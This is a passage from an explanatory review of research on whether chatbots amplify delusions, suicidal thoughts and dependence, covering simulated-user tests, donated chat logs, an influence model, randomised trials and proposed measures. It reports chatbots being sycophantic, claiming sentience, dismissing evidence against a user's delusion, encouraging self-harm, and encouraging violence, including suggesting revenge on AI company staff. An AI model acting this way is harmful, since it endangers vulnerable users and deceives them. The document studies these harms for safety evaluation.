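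Clearer instructions could settle a disagreement of that kind. Other disagreements are about what good care involves. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 replies and agreed poorly because they gave different weight to safety, keeping the person engaged and cultural context. A psychiatrist who puts safety first may want the chatbot to give a crisis number immediately, while one who worries about losing the person's trust may want it to listen first. More precise instructions would make their scores match only by requiring one to follow the other's approach. In Bentley's study, disagreement was particularly common over how well the chatbot had guided the user to human care.

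The LLM judge agreed well with the majority view of Bentley's clinicians, at 0.81. But the four models that Bentley and colleagues tried as judges missed between 15% and 23% of the behaviour that the clinicians considered potentially very harmful. The simulated users were also less varied than planned. Some were told to be open about their suicidal thoughts and others to be guarded, but the clinicians' impression of how much each user disclosed matched those instructions only 36.5% of the time. VERA-MH may therefore be less reliable for users who reveal little, and most chatbots in Peart's study served those users worst.

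## Logs of real conversations

Simulated users do what a prompt tells them, so researchers also need to read what real people and chatbots wrote to each other. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Moore and colleagues, examines logs from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such users, and journalists referred some of the others.

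The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations have 14 messages or fewer, but the longest has 5,067. Two people's logs make up nearly half of all the messages, and the shortest log has 125 messages.

All 19 logs show signs of delusional thinking, because the researchers left out logs that didn't. Nine involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine involved the idea that AI is sentient. One user began by writing a screenplay, grew attached to a character in it, and developed romantic feelings for the chatbot after it played that character and wrote love letters. Another user showed the chatbot articles and comments from friends that contradicted its claims to be sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others wanted to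 suppress. In that case, the chatbot did more than reflect the user's beliefs.

### Labelling the messages

The researchers drew up 28 codes, each describing something a message might contain, such as a user expressing loneliness or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label the messages. The model read each message along with the three before it and scored how clearly the message matched a code, from 0 to 10. Most codes required a score of at least 7, but those concerning harm required at least 9.

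To check the labels, the researchers had three people rate each of 560 messages. Gemini had marked half of these as matching a code, and the researchers drew the other half at random. Gemini gave the same answer as the majority of raters 78% of the time. Corrected for chance, its agreement with the majority was 0.57, compared with 0.61 among the raters themselves.

Most of Gemini's mistakes were false alarms. In the random half, it found the code in 49 messages, and the human majority found it in only 25. The rates based on its labels are therefore probably too high, although 280 messages spread over 28 codes are too few to correct any single rate. Accuracy also varied between codes. Gemini's agreement with people was only 0.08 on the code for a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities.

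### Sycophancy, romance and long conversations

The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, and more than 45% of all messages, from users and chatbots together, showed signs of delusion. The March 2026 preprint also gives a sycophancy figure of more than 80%, but the researchers' summary of the published paper gives only the lower figure.

Both categories are broad. Sycophancy includes summarising what the user has just written, as good listeners also do. The chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages. More worryingly, 37.5% of their messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. The signs of delusion include mystical talk about an AI "awakening" as well as endorsement of impossible beliefs. In 21.2% of their messages, the chatbots implied that they were sentient.

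The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the same chatbots flattered other users less. If they were just as sycophantic with millions of people who came to no harm, sycophancy alone would not explain these 19 cases.

In some exchanges, the chatbot seems to mirror the user. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages. It was also 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience, which goes further than returning the user's affection.

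Moore and colleagues also tested whether certain kinds of messages predicted longer conversations, adjusting for how far into the conversation each message came. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed sentience or attributed grand significance to the user.

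Affection may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved may both talk longer and express more affection. Very long conversations also strongly influence the result because the analysis treats each message as a separate data point. The conversation with 5,067 messages supplies as many data points as about 360 conversations of median length.

### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

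Gemini marked 81 user messages as expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Two researchers read all 81 and confirmed 69. They did not check the unmarked messages in the same way, so they may have missed people who expressed such thoughts indirectly.

The chatbots acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4%. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases. These categories can overlap, since a chatbot can acknowledge someone's feelings and also suggest a crisis line.

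Seven cases are too few for a precise rate. Even if the 69 messages were independent, the true rate for such users could be from about 5% to 19%. The estimate is even less certain because the messages came from at most 19 people, and several may have come from the same conversation. But the result does show that chatbots sometimes encouraged self-harm in real conversations, and that they often neither discouraged it nor offered a referral.

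The replies to violent thoughts were worse. In the 82 confirmed cases, the chatbots discouraged violence 16.7% of the time and encouraged or facilitated it 33.3% of the time. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge if he still wanted to.

The preprint gives the rate at which chatbots encouraged violence as 17% in one place and a third in another. The published summary gives 33.3%. The 17% is probably an error, since it almost matches the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbots discouraged violence.

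### Four pathways of influence

These rates don't show who influenced whom. Mehta and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Moore's, studied this in 390,447 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots. They labeled 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' messages as endorsing delusions.

The chatbots' higher rate may partly reflect their longer messages, which have more room for endorsements, as with the counts of suicide mentions in the Raine case. It does not mean that the chatbots led users. The labels also contain errors. Human raters confirmed 75% of the chatbot endorsements that the software found and 67% of the user endorsements, and the software missed about a fifth of each. If those error rates hold throughout the logs, the true figures are nearer 26% for chatbots and 13% for users.

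To separate the two sides' influence, Mehta and colleagues built a statistical model with four pathways:

- The chatbot influences the user, which they call belief reinforcement.
- The user influences the chatbot, which is mirroring.
- The chatbot influences itself, which is chatbot self-influence.
- The user influences herself, which they call belief entrenchment.

The model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because influences can then simply be added together. Adding 0.7 to the log-odds roughly doubles the odds, and adding 1 multiplies them by about 2.7. There is one equation for each speaker:

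Log-odds for the user's message = α(user) + β(chatbot→user) × z(chatbot→user) + β(user→user) × z(user→user)

Log-odds for the chatbot's message = α(chatbot) + β(user→chatbot) × z(user→chatbot) + β(chatbot→chatbot) × z(chatbot→chatbot)

Here α is the speaker's baseline, β is the strength of a pathway, and z is the influence that has built up along that pathway. For a typical participant, α is −2.98 for the user and −2.57 for the chatbot. If no earlier message in the conversation has endorsed a delusion, the chance that the next one does is about 5% for the user and 7% for the chatbot.

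A third equation updates the accumulated influence each time the speaker in question writes another message:

New z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u)

The variable u is the number of new endorsements. When one speaker influences the other, u is the number of endorsements since the other's last message. When a speaker influences itself, u is 1 if its last message endorsed a delusion and 0 otherwise. The influence fades faster when the decay rate, λ, is larger. Every z starts at zero in a new conversation.

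### One endorsement, three turns later

Suppose a user suspects that her neighbour is signalling to her through the streetlights, the chatbot agrees once, and nobody endorses the idea again. The table applies the average strengths and decay rates to a single endorsement along each pathway. A turn here is one message from the speaker being influenced.

| Pathway | Strength (β) | Decay rate (λ) | Log-odds added after 1 turn | After 2 turns | After 3 turns |
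|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| User to herself | 1.01 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

The chatbot's agreement has the same strength, 1.25, whether it influences the user or the chatbot itself. After three turns, the effect on the user is 1.25 × e^(−0.86 × 3), or about 0.09. The effect on the chatbot is 1.25 × e^(−0.27 × 3), or about 0.56.

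After the chatbot endorses a delusion, the chance that the user's next message does so too rises from about 5% to 8%, but it is almost back to 5% by the user's third message. The chance that the chatbot's next reply endorses a delusion rises from about 7% to 17%, and it is still 12% three replies later. After such a remark, the chatbot is therefore much more likely than the user to return to the delusion.

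Mirroring has an initial strength of 5.68 but fades to 1.25 by the first reply, which is still the largest immediate effect in the table. Mehta and colleagues correctly conclude that chatbots influence users for longer than users influence chatbots, but after three turns both effects are very small, at 0.09 and 0.06.

### When endorsements come close together

The influence of endorsements adds up if a new one arrives before the earlier ones have faded. Suppose the chatbot agrees about the streetlights in three replies in a row. At the next reply, the first endorsement still adds 0.56, the second 0.73 and the third 0.95, for a total of 2.24. The chance of a fourth endorsement is then about 42%, up from 7% at the start.

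If four ordinary replies separate each endorsement from the next, the total after the third is only 1.27, and the chance of another is about 21%. Three endorsements therefore have very different effects depending on how close together they are, a difference that a count for the whole conversation would not show.

The chatbot's influence on the user also builds up, but much less than its influence on itself. Even if the chatbot endorsed the idea in every reply, the effect on the user's next message would level off at about 0.92, which raises the chance that she endorses it from 5% to 11%. The chatbot's influence on itself levels off at about 4. But even a small influence from the chatbot can have a lasting effect on the user, because once she endorses the idea, her own messages make further endorsements more likely, and that influence can build up to about 3.

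The logs show the same imbalance. On average, chatbot self-influence added 1.09 to the log-odds of a chatbot message. The chatbot added 0.38 to the log-odds of a user message, about as much as the 0.39 from the user's own earlier messages. Mirroring added 0.24 on average, partly because users endorsed delusions less often than chatbots did. Chatbot self-influence exceeded 2 in a quarter of chatbot messages, which is enough to multiply the odds by more than seven. The chatbot's influence on the user exceeded 2 in fewer than 1% of user messages.

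Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has set it in motion. In their model, the chatbot's consistency with itself matters more than sycophancy, which they note has been the focus of public discussion. The repetition experiments and SIM-VAIL's replaced replies also suggest that a chatbot's own words affect what it writes later. Safety tests should therefore check both whether a chatbot avoids endorsing a delusion and whether it can recover after endorsing one.

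### Testing the model without the chatbot's influence

Mehta and colleagues then fitted a second model to represent the rival explanation. In this model, the chatbot could still mirror the user but had no influence on her, so her messages depended only on her baseline and her own earlier messages.

They compared the models by log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the data (closer to zero is better). The full model scored −128,698.67 and the reduced one −130,192.91. The test statistic is twice the difference, about 2,988, which is too large for chance to explain. If the chatbot had no influence and the model were otherwise correct, the statistic would average about 3, because the full model has three extra parameters.

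Even a weak influence would be easy to detect in 180,921 user messages, so the large statistic doesn't show that the influence was strong. Averaged over those messages, the full model assigned what the user actually did a probability about 0.8% higher in relative terms, such as 90.7% instead of 90%. Most user messages contain no delusion and are easy to predict, so the improvement may be much greater at the few points where a conversation changes direction.

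### Why prediction over time does not prove influence

Mehta and colleagues tested for a kind of predictive link that statisticians call "Granger causality", after the economist Clive Granger. Despite the name, such a link does not prove that one thing causes another. A falling barometer, for example, improves a forecast of rain but does not cause the rain.

The chatbot's replies could predict a user's delusions without causing them. Suppose a user writes, "Funny how the streetlight flickered again," which is too vague to count as a delusion. The chatbot suggests that someone is signalling to her, and in her next message she says that her neighbour is. The chatbot's endorsement precedes and predicts hers, but she may already have believed that her neighbour was signalling to her. The model cannot distinguish this from a case in which the chatbot gave her the idea, because it uses only the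 yes-or-no labels.

Labelling errors can produce a similar pattern. The software missed about a fifth of the users' endorsements. If the chatbot echoed one of these and the software labelled the echo correctly, the label on the chatbot's reply would reflect a belief that the user's own labels had missed. That label would then help predict her next message even if she ignored the reply. The software was also given the three preceding messages when it labelled each one, so it might count a reply such as "Yes, exactly" as an endorsement because of what the chatbot had just written.

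Errors can also hide a real influence, so the estimate could be too high or too low. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the labels as correct and cannot rule out causes outside the transcript. The model also includes only endorsements, so it can't show what happens when a chatbot questions a delusion.

Apparent self-influence by the chatbot has a similar alternative explanation. A user who keeps asking about the streetlights, without saying what she believes, may draw repeated endorsements from the chatbot. The model could attribute these to the chatbot's earlier replies when her questions prompted them. Researchers can test for self-influence by experiment, however, because they can change a chatbot's earlier replies without putting anyone at risk.

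### Selected users and older chatbots

The 19 people had severe delusional episodes and gave their logs to a study of chatbot harm. If a chatbot endorses strange ideas in chats with a thousand people and only the few it persuades come forward, the average strength of 1.25 describes those few and leaves out people who laughed at the chatbot's suggestion or closed the window.

The chatbot's estimated influence varied even within this group. If it follows a bell curve, its strength lies between about 0 and 2.5 for 95% of similar users, so a few were hardly influenced. That range is uncertain because it is based on only 19 people.

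Of the 11 participants whose main chatbot is known, ten mostly used GPT-4o and one used GPT-5. *DelusionEval* gives some idea of how newer models would have replied. It shows models conversation excerpts of up to 20 messages, which the researchers chose because the original replies showed harmful behaviour. In the excerpts chosen for delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, 86.2% of the original replies showed such behaviour, compared with 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies.

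Much of that difference comes from how the researchers selected the conversations. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but its rate was 50.3% when they ran it on the same messages. The original chatbots may also have had memories or system prompts that the test left out. The fairer comparison is therefore between 50.3% and 15.6%, which is still a large improvement. Another newer model, the version of Grok 4.20 without step-by-step reasoning, showed the behaviour in about 70% of its replies.

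The researchers also varied how much of the earlier conversation the chatbot could see. With 350 more messages, it failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. Adding 100 messages raised the rate of delusion-related replies by about four percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. A long history can therefore make replies worse, which supports the part of Mehta's model that concerns the chatbot's own messages.

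### Counts from larger groups of users

Donated logs cannot show how common these conversations are, because that requires a sample not selected for harm. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, a chatbot designed for mental-health support. Half were from September 2025 and half from December, and all the users had agreed to share their data for research.

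The study measured whether users who mentioned suicide or self-injury received crisis resources. An LLM judge flagged 800 conversations that might mention either. Ash's separate safety system, which shows a banner with crisis resources, had detected 456 of them. Psychologists read the other 344 and confirmed a mention in 80. Ash itself had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80. The three conversations without any crisis resources were about self-injury, not suicide.

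Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800. But the 800 include 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no mention of suicide or self-injury. Among the 80 confirmed conversations that the safety system missed, the rate was 3.75%.

As a further check, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six mentioned suicide or self-injury, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. This suggests that Ash omits needed crisis resources in fewer than 0.5% of all conversations, mainly because few conversations mention these subjects. It is much weaker evidence about how Ash treats the people who do mention them, since six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%.

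Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash, and users who share their data may differ from those who refuse. The choice of outcome matters more for the question of amplification, because a chatbot can give a crisis number and still return to the harmful theme for the next fifty turns. A user's urge to self-harm can also ease in a conversation that fails the test, as seems to have happened in one of the three failures. The user wrote in her feedback that she had wanted to hurt herself that morning and that the urge had gone after she talked to Ash.

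OpenAI's estimates cover far more people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among messages, it estimates that 0.05% contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania.

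OpenAI warns that rare events, such as users writing about suicidal plans, are hard to count. Suppose 1,500 of a million users write about such plans. Software that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would flag 1,350 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. The estimate would be 0.23%, when the true share is 0.15%. A change in the software could therefore be mistaken for a change in how many users write about suicidal plans.

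Even a perfect weekly count of users who mention suicidal thoughts would not show how often chatbots amplify them. It would include, as one person each, a woman who has had such thoughts for years and mentions them once, a man whose thoughts became more intense over forty turns in which the chatbot agreed with him, and someone whom the chatbot persuaded to call a friend.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chatbot use, comes closer to measuring amplification because it looks for effects on the user. It reports a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, and signs that some distortion had occurred in 0.048%. At 100 million conversations a day, about 48,000 would show such signs. But the study doesn't estimate what these users would have believed without the chatbot, so the 0.048% is not a rate of amplification either.

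A company could combine the strengths of these studies by taking a random sample of all conversations in which a theme appears and following the theme from message to message. Mehta's model needs only the labels and the order of the messages, so outside researchers could fit it without reading anyone's private text. Unlike the donated logs, the sample would include users who mentioned a strange belief once and then dropped it. The analysis would still show only whether the chatbot's messages predict the user's, but it could show how often this happens among ordinary users.

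## Randomised studies with people

Chat logs don't record what happens after a conversation ends, such as whether a user made up with her sister or still believes that the streetlights are signalling to her. Researchers can find out by asking people what they thought, felt or did after using a chatbot. Randomly assigning people to different chatbots helps separate the chatbots' effects from changes that would have happened anyway.

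### When a chatbot takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful actions such as forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every one of these posts. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

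The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points, since the figures for the three sets were 48, 51 and 47. On the requests for advice, for example, people affirmed the action 39% of the time. The rates leave out replies that took no clear position, so a model that usually stayed neutral could still get a high score. A typical model explicitly approved or disapproved in only 885 of its replies to the 3,027 requests.

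Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read one reply, which either affirmed their actions or agreed with the Reddit readers who had blamed them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, they rated on seven-point scales how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

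| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people know more about their own lives than about a short story. They were still substantial, at about 25% for feeling in the right and 10% for willingness to repair. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply made a clear difference to these judgements.

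These experiments compare a sycophantic chatbot with a disapproving one but include no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery. Suppose a man first rates himself 4 out of 7 for being in the right. A sycophantic chatbot might raise that to 4.5, and a disapproving one might lower it to 3.5. Flattery would then account for only half of the one-point difference. Cheng and colleagues had trouble creating a neutral comparison because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

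Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the results do not contradict each other. But some of the effect in the earlier experiments may have come from the disapproving chatbot.

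### Three weeks of agreement

In their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns each over three weeks. They discussed questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where the chatbot's agreement could do some harm. The researchers made the neutral version by having a model remove any validation from GPT-4o's replies.

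By the end, participants with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions, at 5.51 compared with 5.70. Both effects are small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers had registered the satisfaction measure as exploratory.

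Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot spent about as much time with others, felt about as well understood by them, had similar emotional well-being, and were no less humble about their own opinions. The chatbot seems to have affected how they judged their social lives more than how they behaved.

Participants' preference for the chatbot's advice appeared early and stayed about the same. But they felt more understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so it could not have learned to suit each person better.

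*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) examines whether participants in a three-week sycophancy study increasingly relied on the chatbot to answer subjective questions about their lives. Such questions became significantly more common over time with the sycophantic version (correlation with time 0.62). The increases with the balanced and challenging versions (0.40 and 0.55) were not significant. However, a direct comparison of the three trends found no difference between them (p = 0.99), so these results don't show that sycophancy caused the rise.

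Ibrahim and colleagues also found that, after one conversation about a personal problem, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than those who had used the neutral one to feel they had already discussed the problem enough. They expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand. Sophie Rottenberg's mother fears that ChatGPT replaced her daughter's conversations with people close to her, but the experiment measured only expectations after conversations about everyday problems.

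### Loneliness, dependence and daily use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. The study varied whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. It measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

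The randomised comparisons showed no significant effects on any of the four outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whichever version they had, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use. Heavy use might have made people lonelier, or people who became lonelier for another reason, such as a breakup, might have used the chatbot more. Participants who trusted the chatbot more or found it more appealing also tended to become more dependent on it, and this dependence could likewise be a cause or a consequence of their use.

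Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is better or worse than using none. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a seven-day experiment with a control group. Loneliness fell after each daily session and was significantly lower than in the control group on four of the seven days. The analysis included only people who completed all seven days, so it may have excluded some who disliked the chatbot and stopped. People may also feel less lonely right after a conversation without being any less lonely a month later.

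### Trials in which chatbots helped

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to provide therapy. The trial recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use Therabot straight away, and the others went on a waiting list. Therabot users exchanged an average of 260 messages with it over about six hours in total. Symptoms of all three conditions improved more among Therabot users than among those on the waiting list.

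Among Therabot users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51%, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points among users and by 4.2 points among people on the waiting list. Therabot therefore accounts for about 3.7 points, a little under half of the fall, which is still a useful benefit. Comparison with a waiting list cannot show whether that benefit came from the therapy itself or from having somewhere to write about one's problems.

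ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that distressed university students who used a conversational AI platform were less anxious after 12 weeks than students in face-to-face group therapy.

Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, while a comparison group discussed something unrelated. Among the people it argued with, belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

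Boissin and colleagues (2025) found similar reductions in conspiracy belief whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Arguing for the theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

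Most people who believe a conspiracy theory are not delusional, so a chatbot that can talk someone out of a conspiracy theory may still fail with a delusion. But these experiments are direct evidence that a chatbot can strengthen a person's false belief.

### The lack of trials on suicidal thoughts

Randomised trials that measure suicidal thoughts after people use a language-model chatbot are hard to find. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment* looks at how well chatbots assess and manage risk, and includes reductions in suicidal thoughts as an outcome. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) introduced a system for passing users with suicidal thoughts from a chatbot to a clinician. The study did not randomise anyone, so it cannot show whether the chatbot made those thoughts better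 or worse.

Trials of treatments for depression could fill part of this gap. Depression questionnaires often include a question about thoughts of death or self-harm, as the one in the Therabot trial does, and researchers could report the answers separately. Trials could also record harm more carefully. The review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* found no study that attributed a serious adverse event to a chatbot, but many studies did not report adverse events at all.

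In a late-2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults for the charity Mental Health UK, which Peart and colleagues cite, 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Of these users, 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis, and 9% said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. Neither group can know what would have happened without the chatbot, so the 9% (about 67 people) is not an estimate of how often chatbots cause such thoughts, but it is a good reason to run trials.

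### Why some studies find harm and others benefit

The chatbot's instructions and training explain much of the difference. Costello and colleagues could raise or lower belief with the same model by changing its instructions. Therabot also took several attempts to develop. According to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), the first version expressed despair and suicidal thoughts of its own, and the second kept blaming users' problems on their parents.

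The review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* notes that clinicians supervised all of Therabot's replies, while most other studies in the review reported no human monitoring. Heinz and colleagues report that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. Together, these come to about one intervention for every four users. At that rate, a service with a million users would need about 250,000 interventions, so the trial is better evidence for a supervised chatbot than for one that people use alone.

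The participants also differed, since Therabot's users had symptoms that could improve, while Ibrahim and colleagues studied the general population. They found no sign that sycophancy had a stronger effect on people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI advice. But a sample of 1,364 is too small to show much about rare vulnerabilities. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, the experiment would have included about one such person.

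Participants in these studies used chatbots far less than the heaviest users in the court cases. The average Therabot user spent about six hours with it in total. By his parents' account, Adam Raine spent that long with ChatGPT in less than two days. Cheng and colleagues measured the effects of a single conversation. Longer exposure might strengthen an effect, or people might get bored and stop paying attention.

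The same chatbot can also look helpful or harmful depending on which outcome a study measures. In the three-week experiment, people found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after talking to it, yet they became less satisfied with their social lives. Someone's sleep or mood could likewise improve while they grow more convinced that their sister is to blame for everything. A study that used only a depression questionnaire, or only a measure of that conviction, would miss one of these changes.

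### What researchers can test without causing serious harm

Researchers cannot ethically assign suicidal or delusional people to a chatbot that reinforces their thoughts, but they can study milder beliefs in people who are unlikely to come to harm. Cheng and colleagues chose relatively minor conflicts to limit distress. After conversations promoting a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues gave participants a corrective one, which reversed the increase in belief.

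These experiments vary how much the chatbot agrees, but not how often it returns to a subject. Researchers could test repetition by asking healthy volunteers who had failed a driving test to talk to one of the two chatbots in the earlier driving-test example. The next day, the volunteers could report how often they had thought about the test and how hopeless they felt.

Safety rules often exclude the people who might be most affected. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot study that excluded people with suicidal thinking, 8% of participants triggered at least one safety alert, but none needed an urgent phone call. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* mentions a study of hospital patients that excluded people who were actively psychotic. Applying results from healthier volunteers to the people these studies exclude means assuming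 that the chatbot affects both groups similarly. Researchers could partly check this by testing whether the effect grows with the severity of volunteers' symptoms.

Trials can also compare chatbots that people could reasonably be offered. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. *Safety and User Experience* compares two versions of the therapy chatbot Woebot, one using generative AI and one following fixed rules. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a small trial with Afghan women, includes both a supportive listener and a waiting list, which helps separate the effect of GPT-4 from that of being listened to.

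In trials with people already at risk, researchers can give everyone the usual safeguards and randomly assign half to also receive an extra feature that might protect them. Crisis-line links are a good candidate for improvement. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) notes that there is little evidence that showing one is effective. In the only study of uptake it mentions, about a third of users said they would follow through. A trial could give everyone the crisis-line number and offer half a direct connection to a counsellor.

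The same design could test a limit on how often a chatbot brings up suicide after the user has changed the subject. If people whose chatbot had the limit reported fewer suicidal thoughts a week later, the ordinary chatbot's repeated mentions of suicide would be a likely cause. The trial would not show that the ordinary chatbot was worse than no chatbot, because every participant would use a chatbot.

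Such a trial might have to be very large. If 5% of users without the feature had suicidal thoughts, compared with 4% of users with it, researchers would need about 6,700 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Therabot trial had 210 people in all. AI companies already try new versions on some of their users, so they could recruit enough people if those users agreed to take part. They would also have to ask participants about suicidal thoughts, which earlier trials suggest is safe.

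## Measures that could detect amplification in a whole conversation

Trials take months, so a company that wants to know whether last week's update made its chatbot worse has to work from the conversations themselves. So does a researcher with a set of donated logs. Both need conversation-level measures, which are numbers computed from a whole conversation. A theme can grow in four ways (frequency, intensity, endorsement and persistence), and each measure below captures only some of them.

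An invented conversation shows how the measures differ. Over 40 turns, a user writes 2,000 words and mentions suicide once in each of 10 messages. The chatbot writes 12,000 words and mentions it 60 times, three times in each of 20 of its 40 replies. In each of those 20 replies, one of the three mentions is part of a referral to a crisis line.

### Counting mentions

The raw ratio of the chatbot's mentions to the user's is 60 ÷ 10, or 6, about the same as in the Raine complaint. A fairer count allows for how much each side wrote:

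Length-adjusted mention ratio = (chatbot mentions ÷ chatbot words) ÷ (user mentions ÷ user words)

Both sides mention suicide five times per thousand words, so the adjusted ratio is 1. If researchers exclude the 20 mentions in referrals but keep the words around them, 40 mentions remain in 12,000 words and the ratio falls to 0.67. If they also exclude the surrounding words, assuming each referral is 60 words long, the ratio is 0.74. Either method is reasonable if researchers use the same one for every chatbot.

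This ratio captures frequency, and wordiness can distort it. If the chatbot spread the same 60 mentions over 24,000 words, the ratio would halve, but the user would still read 60 mentions. The ratio also reveals nothing about what the chatbot wrote on the subject, which requires a measure of endorsement:

Endorsement rate = messages that endorse the theme ÷ messages that raise it

Here, endorsing the theme means treating suicide as a reasonable way out. The user does this in two of her ten messages on the subject (20%), and in the other eight she writes that the thoughts frighten her. The chatbot does it in 12 of its 20 replies on the subject (60%). By the adjusted mention ratio, the chatbot mentions suicide less than the user does, but when it does mention suicide, it endorses it three times as often.

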